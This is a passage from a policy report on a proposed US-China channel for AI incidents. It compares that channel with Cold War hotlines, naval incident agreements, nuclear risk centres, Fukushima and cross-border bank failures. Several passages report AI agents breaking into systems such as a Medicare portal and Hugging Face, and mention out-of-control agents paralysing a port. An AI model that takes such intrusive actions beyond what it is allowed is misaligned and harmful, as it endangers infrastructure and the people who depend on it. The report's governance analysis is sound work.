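The Trump administration has put more of the responsibility on the companies. Before the September talks, it suggested that American and Chinese AI labs should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to one of Chen's sources. Hong Kong's Now Finance reported that after meeting He, Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion and that labs could slow down their research at any time. His point about blame is fair, but the administration has also offered to warn China about serious incidents, and it can't do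 that reliably if companies decide when to tell it about them.

American developers may also be wary of telling their government about flaws if the details could end up in Beijing. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable model. An incident notice might have to describe the weakness that an agent exploited, and another attacker could use that weakness before anyone fixed it. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well both sides protect such information.

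### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, sets out the most detailed public plan for the channel. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, published these provisional recommendations after the Beijing summit. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Gradual problems, such as a model that slowly gets worse, do not count. The Medicare break-in probably would not count either, though a paralysed port might.

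Under the plan, the State Department would lead the US end of the channel because it already runs the US end of a similar centre for nuclear notices. CAISI would supply technical knowledge and contacts with developers. In one version, the director would come from the State Department and the deputy from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the CAC. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the CAC lead, because it has both technical knowledge and access to senior leaders, and could pass a notice to experts without first sending it up the political chain.

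This division lets the two institutions handle the decisions in an incident better than either could alone, because a diplomat can speak for the state and a CAISI engineer can ask the developer what the agent did. But CAISI's agreements with American developers cover testing before release, and Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They want to start on the channel anyway, because building it will take time and AI is advancing quickly.

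The channel would be voluntary and only for communication. Neither government would have an enforceable duty to send a notice, stop a model or accept blame. The channel would carry technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, stolen models and out-of-control agents. Other channels would handle intelligence exchanges, disputes about responsibility and openly hostile acts by either state. Staff would also exchange routine messages so that the line works when they need it.

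These limits make the plan easier to accept. Elmgren and Koh worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, and think the best protection is a channel that both governments want for their own safety. But the limits also let a government stay silent about an incident without breaking a promise. If an American model broke into a Chinese system by a method that US intelligence agencies also use, Washington would have a strong reason to say nothing.

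Separating accidents from hostile acts may be the hardest part in practice. In the Ningbo case, nobody would know during the first hours which had happened. If the channel closes as soon as one side suspects an attack, the two sides can't use it to share reassuring facts when those would be most useful.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, proposed a broader dialogue to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notices, and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group. Subgroups below it would bring together technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry to work on civilian and military questions. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

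The main addition is seats for industry. An engineer from a developer could point out that a proposed form requires logs that companies delete after a week, or that a threshold would cover thousands of harmless events. Developers would also help with the review after an incident, since only they can explain some failures. But a company that helps draft the definition of an incident has an interest in keeping it narrow.

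The two governments have so far put the dialogue under Bessent and He instead, and have published no role for the State Department, CAISI, the foreign ministry or the CAC in running the channel. IAPS's arrangement could still work within this structure if Bessent and He gave the daily work to those four bodies.

### The objection to a channel between states

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US group that works on nuclear weapons and other technological risks, published a more basic criticism, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026). Al-Sayed objects to copying the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 to exchange notices. A government that sends a notice about its own missiles has the relevant information and is responsible for the missiles. But private companies hold the information about advanced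 AI, and the US government often learns of an incident only when a company reports it. Al-Sayed concludes that a similar channel for AI is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. She adds that talks between states can draw attention away from failures that a developer should answer for.

The Medicare case supports much of this. OpenAI waited 29 days before it told the victim. If the portal had been Chinese and the channel had already existed, the American duty officer would have had nothing to send during that time unless OpenAI had chosen to tell Washington first.

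The industry seats IAPS proposes only partly answer the objection. They would give developers a part in designing the procedure and reviewing incidents, but a company can attend every meeting and still wait a month to report the next break-in. A duty to report would close that gap, but it would have to come from domestic law because Bessent and He cannot create one themselves.

A channel would still have some use, because the affected government can also ask questions through it. If a Chinese network operator noticed an attack before the developer did, as Hugging Face did in July, Beijing could ask Washington whether it came from an American model. American officials could then call the few companies whose agents could have carried it out. Without legal powers, the officials might not get a full answer, but a company would find it harder to delay if its government asked directly than if it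 had to decide by itself whether to come forward.

A government can also assure another that it did not order an AI intrusion, which no developer can do on its behalf. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche's point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an AI intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China has the same worry about malfunctions. Sam Altman could tell Beijing that OpenAI had not meant to enter a Chinese power grid, but he couldn't speak for the National Security Agency. Beijing would be more likely to believe a denial from the US government if it came with OpenAI's logs.

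## Military hotlines and incident agreements between rivals

Long before AI, rival armed forces needed ways to tell each other that an alarming event was not an attack. The United States has had a hotline to Moscow since 1963 and one to Beijing since 1998. Soviet leaders used theirs in several crises, but Chinese leaders have often not answered American calls. The difference depends partly on who may speak for each government and partly on whether its leaders want to talk.

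### The 1963 hotline

During the Cold War, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent urgent messages home by telegram. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled hoping that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office and not stop to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 convinced the U.S. and Soviet governments that they needed a faster way to communicate.

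The US-Soviet *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) set up a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government must keep its end working and promptly deliver incoming messages to its own head of government, but neither has to reply.

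The planners chose printed text over a telephone because a hasty remark or a bad translation could make a crisis worse. Operators tested the line 24 times a day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), but leaders used it sparingly.

The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, count 19 messages between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, in six days. The equipment was quick. The archive copy of one *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) shows that Johnson approved it at 8:47 a.m., American operators sent it at 8:57 and Soviet operators received it at 8:59.

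Decisions in Moscow took longer. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, was in session throughout the war, and Simon and Simon think it worked out most or all of Kosygin's messages. On 6 June, it took about ten hours to send a message after the Politburo had decided on it.

The hotline worked best for passing on facts. On 8 June, Johnson used it to tell Kosygin about an attack on the USS Liberty, an American ship in the Mediterranean. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The hotline was much less useful for bargaining. When the two leaders argued over ceasefire terms on 6 June, they repeated positions that had deadlocked their ambassadors at the United Nations hours earlier, and the ambassadors then worked out the deal. On 10 June, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if the United States did not make Israel stop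 fighting. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to sound out an American official about how Washington would react, but the leaders finished their exchange before the officer and the official met for lunch.

### Naval officers who met every year

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept the talks away from political attention. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in May 1972.

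The agreement requires captains and pilots to avoid collisions, keep a safe distance from ships they are watching, and refrain from simulated attacks, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. After an incident, the naval attachés (officers posted to the embassies) pass on the information. Delegations meet once a year to review how the agreement is working.

These delegations mostly discussed things that their own navies could change. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the Soviets stopped a pattern of harassment when the Americans complained, and that the US Navy had changed how its planes approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. Lehman had reason to praise his own navy's talks, but he named specific practices that each side gave up. That is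 better evidence than his later remark that incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s, since they could have become rarer for other reasons.

The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the American delegation went to Moscow in May. The delegation declined the more lavish entertainment, which annoyed the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The two navies were still holding the consultations in July 2019, according to the US Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

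### Centres that pass on set notices

Warner later became a senator, and in 1983 he and Senator Sam Nunn backed a plan for joint centres to help manage nuclear crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments agreed on in 1987 do much less. The official account accompanying the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) rules out a role in managing crises. The centres use formats agreed beforehand to exchange notices that treaties require, beginning with notices of ballistic missile launches. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Their representatives meet at least once a year, but only to discuss how the centres function.

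The staff do not negotiate, because diplomats have already settled what each notice must contain. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) describe the notices as "in essence preauthorized", meaning that staff do not have to call a superior about each one. Staff also test the line every two hours. In 2022, the year Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US centre sent 1,182 notices under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but the US and Russian centres kept exchanging test messages.

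Either centre can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the US military went on high alert while the Pentagon's link to Moscow was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the US centre to tell Russia that the alert was not directed at it.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with an incident in 1995. Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket. The foreign ministry could not act on the notice, which never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar crews took the rocket for a possible attack, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the nuclear briefcases. A notice to the Russian centre, which is inside the defence ministry, would probably have worked better, although nobody has established why the original got lost. Gottemoeller and Zhukov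 concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a nuclear escalation.

### The lines to Beijing

The US and Chinese defence ministries signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. Like the 1972 agreement, it provides for yearly meetings, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. The delegations can discuss how ships should communicate and avoid accidents. But the text, published as the Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), contains no rules of conduct for captains. The two sides promise to encourage consultations "as appropriate". They added non-binding rules of behaviour in 2014.

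These meetings have been easier to stop than the Soviet ones. The 2020 session did not take place, and the United States accused China of skipping it. China cancelled the talks in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*. They resumed after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023.

A hotline between the US and Chinese presidents dates from 1998. A defense telephone link between the two countries' defense ministries followed in 2008. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated his counterpart on a promotion, according to DVIDS's *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

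A side that wants to hold a call over the Defense Telephone Link normally gives 48 hours' written notice, stating who wants to speak to whom and why. An annex, the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), drops the advance notice in a crisis. The other side should then answer yes or no in writing within 24 hours, and may offer someone else if the person requested is unavailable. Either side may also delegate the call to a lower-ranking officer. All of this is voluntary, and a government can wait most of the 24 hours, refuse the call, and still have followed the procedure.

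The cases below come mainly from Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*.

| Year | Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Bill Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide; the US plane lands on Hainan Island | The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, calls the foreign ministry | No answer for 12 hours |
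| 2020 | China fears that President Trump will start a conflict before the US election | General Mark Milley calls his counterpart on the defense telephone link | The call goes through |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country | Austin asks to speak to Defence Minister Wei Fenghe | Wei declines |

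Pacific Forum (2022) puts the silence in 2001 at 24 hours, but its length is uncertain. The defense telephone link did not exist yet, but the presidential hotline did, and neither president used it.

Milley reportedly promised his Chinese counterpart in 2020 that he would call before any attack. He knew China needed this reassurance partly because unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon about China's worries.

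### Who may answer the telephone

Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese officials below the top often cannot answer. In the American system, officers lower in the chain of command may make decisions as events unfold. The Chinese system sends orders down more readily than it sends information up, and a junior official who talks to a foreign government may be accused of being under its influence. Officials are therefore reluctant to speak until the leadership has settled its position, which can take days.

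In the 2001 case, for example, more than 12 hours of silence passed before Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, traced her Chinese counterpart to a barbecue in Argentina and got the hosts to bring him a telephone. Geographical quotes her as saying "Tell your leaders to take our call," because she needed him to carry a message to people with more authority.

Officials with matching job titles can also have different powers. After becoming US defense secretary in January 2021, Austin wanted to speak to General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that controls China's armed forces. Beijing insisted on his official counterpart, defence minister Wei. Wei ranked below Xu and had less say over military operations, whereas a US defense secretary commands the armed forces under the president's authority. By May, Austin had tried and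 failed three times to arrange a call, according to Asia Times (2021).

Each side had a precedent. Austin's predecessors had usually spoken to Wei, but James Mattis had met Xu about three years earlier, according to Haenle's *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021). Austin gave way in April 2022 and talked to Wei for about 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Secretary Austin speaks to his Chinese counterpart for the first time* (2022). By then, the two countries' defence chiefs had not spoken for more than a year. During that time, a call with Wei could still have conveyed a warning, even if a promise about Chinese ships or aircraft would have needed someone else's approval.

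### Silence by choice

The competing explanation is that Chinese leaders could answer hotline calls but choose not to. Freeman and McFarland report that experts on China see this as a deliberate policy. In this view, Beijing thinks American sailors and pilots will take more risks near China if a phone call can smooth over a collision, much as a seatbelt makes a speeding driver feel safer. A Chinese defence spokesman made a similar argument in 2021, saying the United States should not ask for a hotline while increasing its forces in the region.

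Some Chinese strategists also describe crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, which a quick reassuring call would waste. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that China is militarily weaker than the United States and so cannot risk being as open, whereas the Soviet Union was roughly the United States' equal. These writings are indirect evidence of what China's leaders think, but they are consistent with how those leaders have behaved.

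The 2023 refusal is the clearest case of China choosing not to talk. Austin was calling the man Beijing had insisted was his counterpart, and Wei's ministry said it declined because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". In 2022 China cancelled several military talks to protest against Pelosi's visit, so the unanswered calls were probably part of the same protest. A lack of authority can't explain the several days of silence in 1999 either, since Clinton was calling China's top leader. Jiang may have wanted to consult colleagues first, but that would more easily explain a delay of hours than one of days.

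A lack of authority to speak better explains the first hours in 2001, when the foreign ministry probably had no agreed position to give. It may also explain what happened in March 2009, after Chinese vessels confronted a US Navy ship. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalled in an Associated Press report carried by Setopati that the Americans called and no one answered. Haenle, who then worked at the White House, says direct talks with the Chinese military helped resolve what appears to be the same incident. Both accounts may be true if the Chinese side began responding once someone in Beijing had permission to speak.

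Both explanations apply to the year without contact between Austin and Beijing. The two posts did carry different powers, but Beijing could have let Xu take one call, and Austin could have agreed sooner to speak with Wei instead.

The successful call of 2020 shows that the Chinese system can respond when its leaders fear an attack and want information, though that call was easy to take because Milley's counterpart only had to listen. Soviet leaders also kept writing to Washington throughout the 1967 war, even though the Politburo decided collectively and sometimes took half a day over a message. A centralised government may therefore be slow to answer, but if it stays silent for days, its leaders probably want it to.

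### Acknowledging a message without replying

Ruhl has proposed a text-only hotline that lets the operator acknowledge a message without sending a formal reply. Freeman and McFarland think this would suit China, because a junior official could confirm receipt without speaking for the government. The official would need advance authorisation for that one act. In 2001 a duty officer at the foreign ministry could have told Prueher within minutes that the leadership had his message, though Washington would still have had to wait for an answer.

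Written messages also help a little when one side refuses to talk, because they arrive even if a minister won't take a call. Austin could have sent Wei his explanation of why the Americans shot down the balloon, and Wei could have read it without appearing to accept it.

But an acknowledgement does not oblige anyone to act. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged the radio messages asking for the drone back and then ignored them. Leaders who want silence can also forbid acknowledgements. An acknowledgement from the wrong office could be worse than none, because the sender would stop trying to reach anyone else. Given the Norwegian rocket case, it would make sense for each acknowledgement to name the office that now has the message.

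Gottemoeller and Zhukov doubt that Beijing would easily accept routine messages without constant supervision from above. But China does have some practice with routine messages through its agreements with Russia, one on notices of missile launches and others, in place since the 1990s, on exchanging data about their border forces. If the United States and China set up the AI incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, they could give its operators the same limited permission to acknowledge messages.

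Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a separate US-China hotline for military AI. A government could use it to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A duty officer with very little authority could report that an operation was under investigation, and in the first hours that may be the only message anyone knows to be true. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea.

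Elmgren and Koh would keep AI notices in civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to interrupt military contacts. The cancelled talks of 2022 support this reasoning. But the foreign ministry, also a civilian body, left Prueher waiting in 2001, so a civilian agency would need the same permission to acknowledge a message.

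## The Fukushima accident and the split between company, government and foreign experts

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was run by a private company, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), whereas in the hotline cases governments commanded the ships and aircraft that caused the alarm. An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 knocked out the plant's power, and the three reactors that had been running lost their cooling. Only TEPCO had staff who could work the pumps and valves. The Japanese government could give TEPCO orders but often didn't know what state the reactors were in. The United States had experts who could help and citizens to protect, but it had no authority over the plant.

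### Who was entitled to decide

A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so operators have to keep pumping in water. Around noon on 12 March, with fresh water running short at the Unit 1 reactor, plant superintendent Masao Yoshida ordered preparations to use seawater, which damages a reactor but is in unlimited supply. At 15:36, before pumping could start, an explosion wrecked the hoses.

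Six people had some say in what happened next. The interim report of a government-appointed inquiry describes most of their powers in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* (Cabinet Secretariat, Japan).

| Person | Entitled to | On 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| Masao Yoshida, plant superintendent | Decide emergency measures at the plant | Ordered seawater and kept it flowing |
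| Masataka Shimizu, TEPCO's president | Support the plant; confirm its most important decisions | Approved the seawater around noon |
| Ichiro Takekuro, senior TEPCO executive | Explain the situation to the prime minister | Asked Yoshida to stop |
| Banri Kaieda, industry minister | Give a reactor's operator legal orders | Ordered TEPCO to use seawater |
| Naoto Kan, prime minister | Instruct the operator, as head of the government's nuclear emergency headquarters | Asked questions, then approved |
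| Haruki Madarame, chair of the Nuclear Safety Commission | Advise | Advised putting water first |

TEPCO's emergency plan allowed the superintendent to exceed his normal authority if the emergency required it. In practice, according to TEPCO, Yoshida used a video link to seek head office's approval for important steps.

### The evening of 12 March

*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, contains the inquiry's reconstruction of the evening. At about 17:55 Kaieda told TEPCO to fill the reactor with seawater, and within ten minutes both the plant and head office knew of the order. Workers cleared radioactive debris and laid several hundred metres of new hose as darkness fell. They started pumping at 19:04. TEPCO reported this to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), two minutes later, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima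 Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* (2011).

Meanwhile, on the fifth floor of his office, Kan asked Madarame, Takekuro and several officials whether the seawater could set off a new nuclear chain reaction. Madarame saw little need to worry, but Kan was not fully convinced. Takekuro knew about the damaged hoses, so he told the group it had an hour or two to decide. They agreed to break off and meet again at about 19:30.

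Officials in the basement of the same building learned at around 19:15 that the pumping had begun, but nobody told the people on the fifth floor. During the break, Takekuro phoned Yoshida to ask whether the pumps and pipes were working. Yoshida said seawater was already going in. Takekuro asked him to stop because the prime minister's office was still discussing it.

Yoshida consulted head office and a TEPCO vice-president near the plant. They told him they had to suspend the pumping until Kan approved it. Yoshida thought this was too dangerous because nobody knew when he would be able to start again. He quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore the order he was about to give, then ordered a stop loudly enough for the whole room to hear. Kan gave his approval soon after his meeting resumed. At 20:20 Yoshida gave the order to restart, although the pumping had continued throughout.

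According to this account, nobody in the government had told TEPCO to stop, and the responsible minister had ordered it to go ahead. Takekuro reported that no decision had been made, and head office treated that as a ban. But the inquiry had not yet interviewed Kan, and it called its description of his meeting tentative.

Yoshida was probably right to keep the water flowing, and TEPCO's plan entitled him to decide. But for almost an hour, head office and much of the government believed that Unit 1 was getting no water. If they had needed to choose which reactor should get the next fire engine, they would have relied on false information. Yoshida could have avoided this by refusing openly, though head office might then have overruled him.

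The person at the scene can also be wrong. On the first night Yoshida believed that an emergency cooling system at Unit 1 was working, so he thought Unit 2 was in more danger. The inquiry found that this mistake delayed releasing pressure from Unit 1 and pumping water into it. Outsiders may therefore be right to question an operator's decision, but they should do so through someone with the authority to change it.

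### A liaison who could not decide

TEPCO had never planned to station anyone in the prime minister's office. It expected to report to NISA, which would inform the rest of the government. But on the first afternoon Kan asked NISA's director-general where the plant's emergency generators were and got no clear answer, so he asked TEPCO to send people who could explain. TEPCO assumed that Takekuro and his three colleagues would stay only briefly, according to the inquiry's final report, *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* (Japan's Cabinet Secretariat).

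It was hard for them to explain anything because mobile phones did not work in the room where they waited, and television was almost their only source of information at first. The ministers and advisers around them also learned about the explosion from television.

Even so, Takekuro's calls influenced decisions at the plant. He and a colleague passed on the group's views on matters such as which reactor should get water first. Yoshida had usually reached a similar conclusion already, but on several occasions he and head office gave weight to the advice even though they thought something else was necessary. The inquiry's examples include releasing pressure from Unit 2 and using fresh water at Unit 3.

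Unlike an agency representative in the incident command system, Takekuro had no delegated authority, and he had to guess what TEPCO would want. TEPCO says he feared that going ahead without Kan would harm later cooperation with the government, and that he expected only a short pause. Those concerns were sensible for someone managing a company's relations with ministers, but they were a poor reason to cut off a reactor's water.

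A narrower mandate for TEPCO's liaison might have worked better. The company could have told the liaison only to pass on questions and answers, and told the plant to change what it was doing only on a clear order from someone entitled to give it. TEPCO concluded that head office had caused confusion by putting an outsider's opinion ahead of the superintendent's judgement. This conclusion shifts some of the blame to the prime minister's office, but it matches TEPCO's pre-accident plan.

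The government had a similar failure close to the plant. Its local headquarters, about 5 km away, could instruct towns only if the prime minister delegated that power, a step the government rehearsed in its yearly drill. NISA officials brought a draft announcement of the delegation to Kan's office on the first evening but did not ask him to approve it. The local headquarters repeatedly asked whether it had the power and got no clear answer. It eventually assumed that it did and went ahead with evacuation measures. A law authorising the headquarters in advance, by transferring the power automatically when Kan declared an emergency, would have removed the doubt.

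### The joint headquarters of 15 March

On the night of 14 March, with Unit 2 in serious danger, Yoshida considered sending away everyone he did not need to control the reactors. Shimizu called ministers about a possible evacuation but did not make clear that essential staff would stay. Kaieda and the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, understood him to mean that TEPCO would abandon the plant. The inquiry could not confirm that TEPCO had ever considered doing so.

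At around 4 a.m. Kan summoned Shimizu, who denied any such plan. Kan then proposed that the government and TEPCO set up a joint headquarters at the company's head office, and Shimizu agreed. Kan headed it, with Kaieda and Shimizu as deputies. No statute provided for such a body, but before Shimizu arrived, Kan and his advisers had concluded that emergency law allowed the prime minister to order its creation. Shimizu's consent made an order unnecessary.

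It put people with different mandates in one room. Kaieda could give a legal order, Shimizu could commit the company, and both could hear Yoshida over TEPCO's video link. Officials from NISA, the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the Tokyo fire department were there too. Until then, NISA's emergency centre had relied on telephone calls through TEPCO staff, and almost nobody there knew the video link existed. From April, government and company representatives also worked in joint project teams on problems such as contaminated water, and NISA staff joined them to prevent delays in approvals.

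The company kept making its own decisions under the joint headquarters. Less than an hour after Prime Minister Kan arrived, a loud boom shook the plant. Yoshida decided on a partial evacuation, and Shimizu approved it while Kan was in the same building. About 70 people stayed to run the plant.

Participants from both the prime minister's office and TEPCO told the inquiry that communication became smoother, but they were judging their own arrangement. Some of the improvement also came earlier, on 13 March, when the prime minister's office got a direct telephone line to the plant and more TEPCO staff. The new body did not settle who was in command when soldiers, police and firefighters began spraying water on the plant from 17 March. On 20 March, Kan had to issue a separate instruction that put the armed forces in charge of coordination.

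Japan may not have kept up the practice. International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) criticizes the prime minister's office for again lacking an effective command structure during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### American experts and the 50-mile advice

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a team in Tokyo from 13 March. It dealt mainly with NISA, which was itself short of information. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Crisis Management* (2012), NRC staff did not know which department or person to ask. US ambassador John Roos turned to Japan's defence minister for help. The two countries' armed forces had prepared ways of working together in a war and could use them at once.

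Carnegie Endowment's *Managing Nuclear Crisis* (2012) reports that the civilian side, by contrast, had no established system for nuclear specialists, disaster relief staff and the officials who managed the alliance to exchange information and make decisions. When the United States offered free equipment, the Japanese side at first mistook the offer for a loan or a sale, which delayed delivery.

With so little information, the NRC prepared for the worst. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told US lawmakers on 16 March that a pool of spent fuel at the plant had no water left, according to a Bloomberg report in an NRC news digest. Japanese forces had seen water in the pool at Unit 4. The NRC doubted them, but they were right, as the Sasakawa study notes.

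On 17 March Roos advised Americans within 50 miles (80 km) of the plant to leave. An NRC log for that day records a recommendation based on US guidelines. Japan's evacuation zone, which Kan had widened on the evening of 12 March, had a radius of 20 km.

Each government was acting within its mandate, since an embassy can advise its own citizens and only Japan could order residents to move. An 80 km zone would also have been much harder for Japan, which had made no practical preparations for evacuating anyone more than 10 km from the plant and would have had to move far more people while responding to the tsunami. But Japanese people living between the Japanese and American evacuation limits learned that their closest ally was telling its own citizens to leave. The Sasakawa study found that this confused them and deepened their distrust of their own government.

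The distance also limited American help. Under their own rules, US forces could not go within 80 km of a nuclear disaster abroad. They sent two barges to help supply fresh water for cooling, but had to hand them over to Japan for the last part of the journey.

### The US-Japan coordination meetings

NRC representatives and Japanese officials held the first regular meeting at Japan's defence ministry on 18 March, with people from the US embassy and US forces also present. Nobushige Takamizawa, a senior defence official, opened it by telling everyone to keep even the meeting's existence secret, according to *PROMETHEUS TRAP (13)*, a newspaper account of the crisis.

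A broader series of meetings, the "Hosono Process", began on 22 March. Goshi Hosono, a special adviser to Kan, moderated. The Japanese side included the relevant ministries and agencies, the military's joint staff and TEPCO executives. The American side included the embassy, US forces in Japan, the NRC and the Department of Energy. Roos, Jaczko and Admiral Patrick Walsh, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, attended on 28 March.

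For the first time, American experts had regular access to TEPCO and to the ministries that could approve its actions. The participants set up project teams on subjects such as radiation shielding, fuel rods and medical support. Much of the recorded business was practical. At one meeting, Hosono's team asked for hydraulic hoses with couplers, radiation shielding for vehicles and protective clothing, according to a State Department email in NRC files. An NRC list from April gives each request, its status and the American agency responsible. One entry, for radiation monitors, shows that equipment had already left San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California.

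The Americans could settle such requests quickly partly because the US aid agency could pay from its existing disaster funds. They could also give technical advice, such as the NRC's recommendation to switch from seawater to fresh water, but they couldn't give TEPCO orders or change Japan's evacuation zone. In a letter about the NRC's part in the crisis, its chairman described the agency's role as monitoring, understanding and communicating about nuclear safety events.

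The Sasakawa study describes the use of several competing channels as the biggest mistake of the crisis, and the Hosono meetings as the core of joint decision-making. The older route did not close at once. NRC emails of 23 March discuss a Japanese request for another informal meeting at the defence ministry. The study attributes much of the cooperation to an alliance of more than 50 years and to personal ties. It says the arrangement would probably not transfer easily to other cases. The United States and China could not count on such an alliance or such personal ties in an AI incident.

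### A reactor and an AI model

Fukushima resembles an AI incident in that the company had the controls and most of the facts, the government could give orders, and foreigners had to ask for both information and action. Takekuro's mistake would also be easy to repeat. Suppose in the port case the developer's lobbyist is with a Chilean minister and phones the duty engineer to say that the minister has not yet decided whether the agent should stay off. The engineer could take this as permission to restart it. Yoshida had to keep the water running, whereas the engineer has to keep the agent halted, but in both cases the safeguard should stay in place while the decision is pending.

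The comparison is weaker on location and control. Fukushima Daiichi was a single site with one licensed operator, so Kan could drive to the operator's head office and find the people who ran the plant. In the port case, control is split between a developer and a cloud operator with servers in another country, so several companies and governments would have to agree on where to meet and who should lead before they could set up a joint headquarters.

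Japanese law also set out the operator's duties in advance. Yoshida sent the first legally required notice within about five minutes of the plant losing power, while OpenAI waited weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. But legal duties did not make the plant safe. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, from Japan's parliament, the National Diet, called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed regulators and TEPCO's managers for putting off countermeasures.

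Foreign governments could also check on Fukushima themselves, which they would not be able to do in most AI incidents. US aircraft measured contamination on the ground every day, and the Department of Energy published the results. In the port case, Chile would have to rely on the developer's logs.

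## Cross-border bank failures from Lehman Brothers to Credit Suisse

Japan's government could give orders to the company that ran the Fukushima plant, but a large international bank has offices and debts in dozens of countries, and each country's authorities control only the part under their own law. In 2008 several bank rescues ran into trouble because the negotiators had not secured every consent they needed. Regulators then set up a permanent group for each of the largest banks to plan what each member would do if the bank failed.

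### The guarantee that Barclays could not give

By Thursday 11 September 2008, Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, was about to run out of cash. The next evening the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed, part of the US central bank), met the heads of the big Wall Street banks. The British bank Barclays was interested in buying Lehman without its worst assets. By Sunday the Wall Street banks had agreed to finance about $30 billion of those assets, according to *Too Big to Fail*, testimony by the New York Fed's general counsel (Baxter, 2010).

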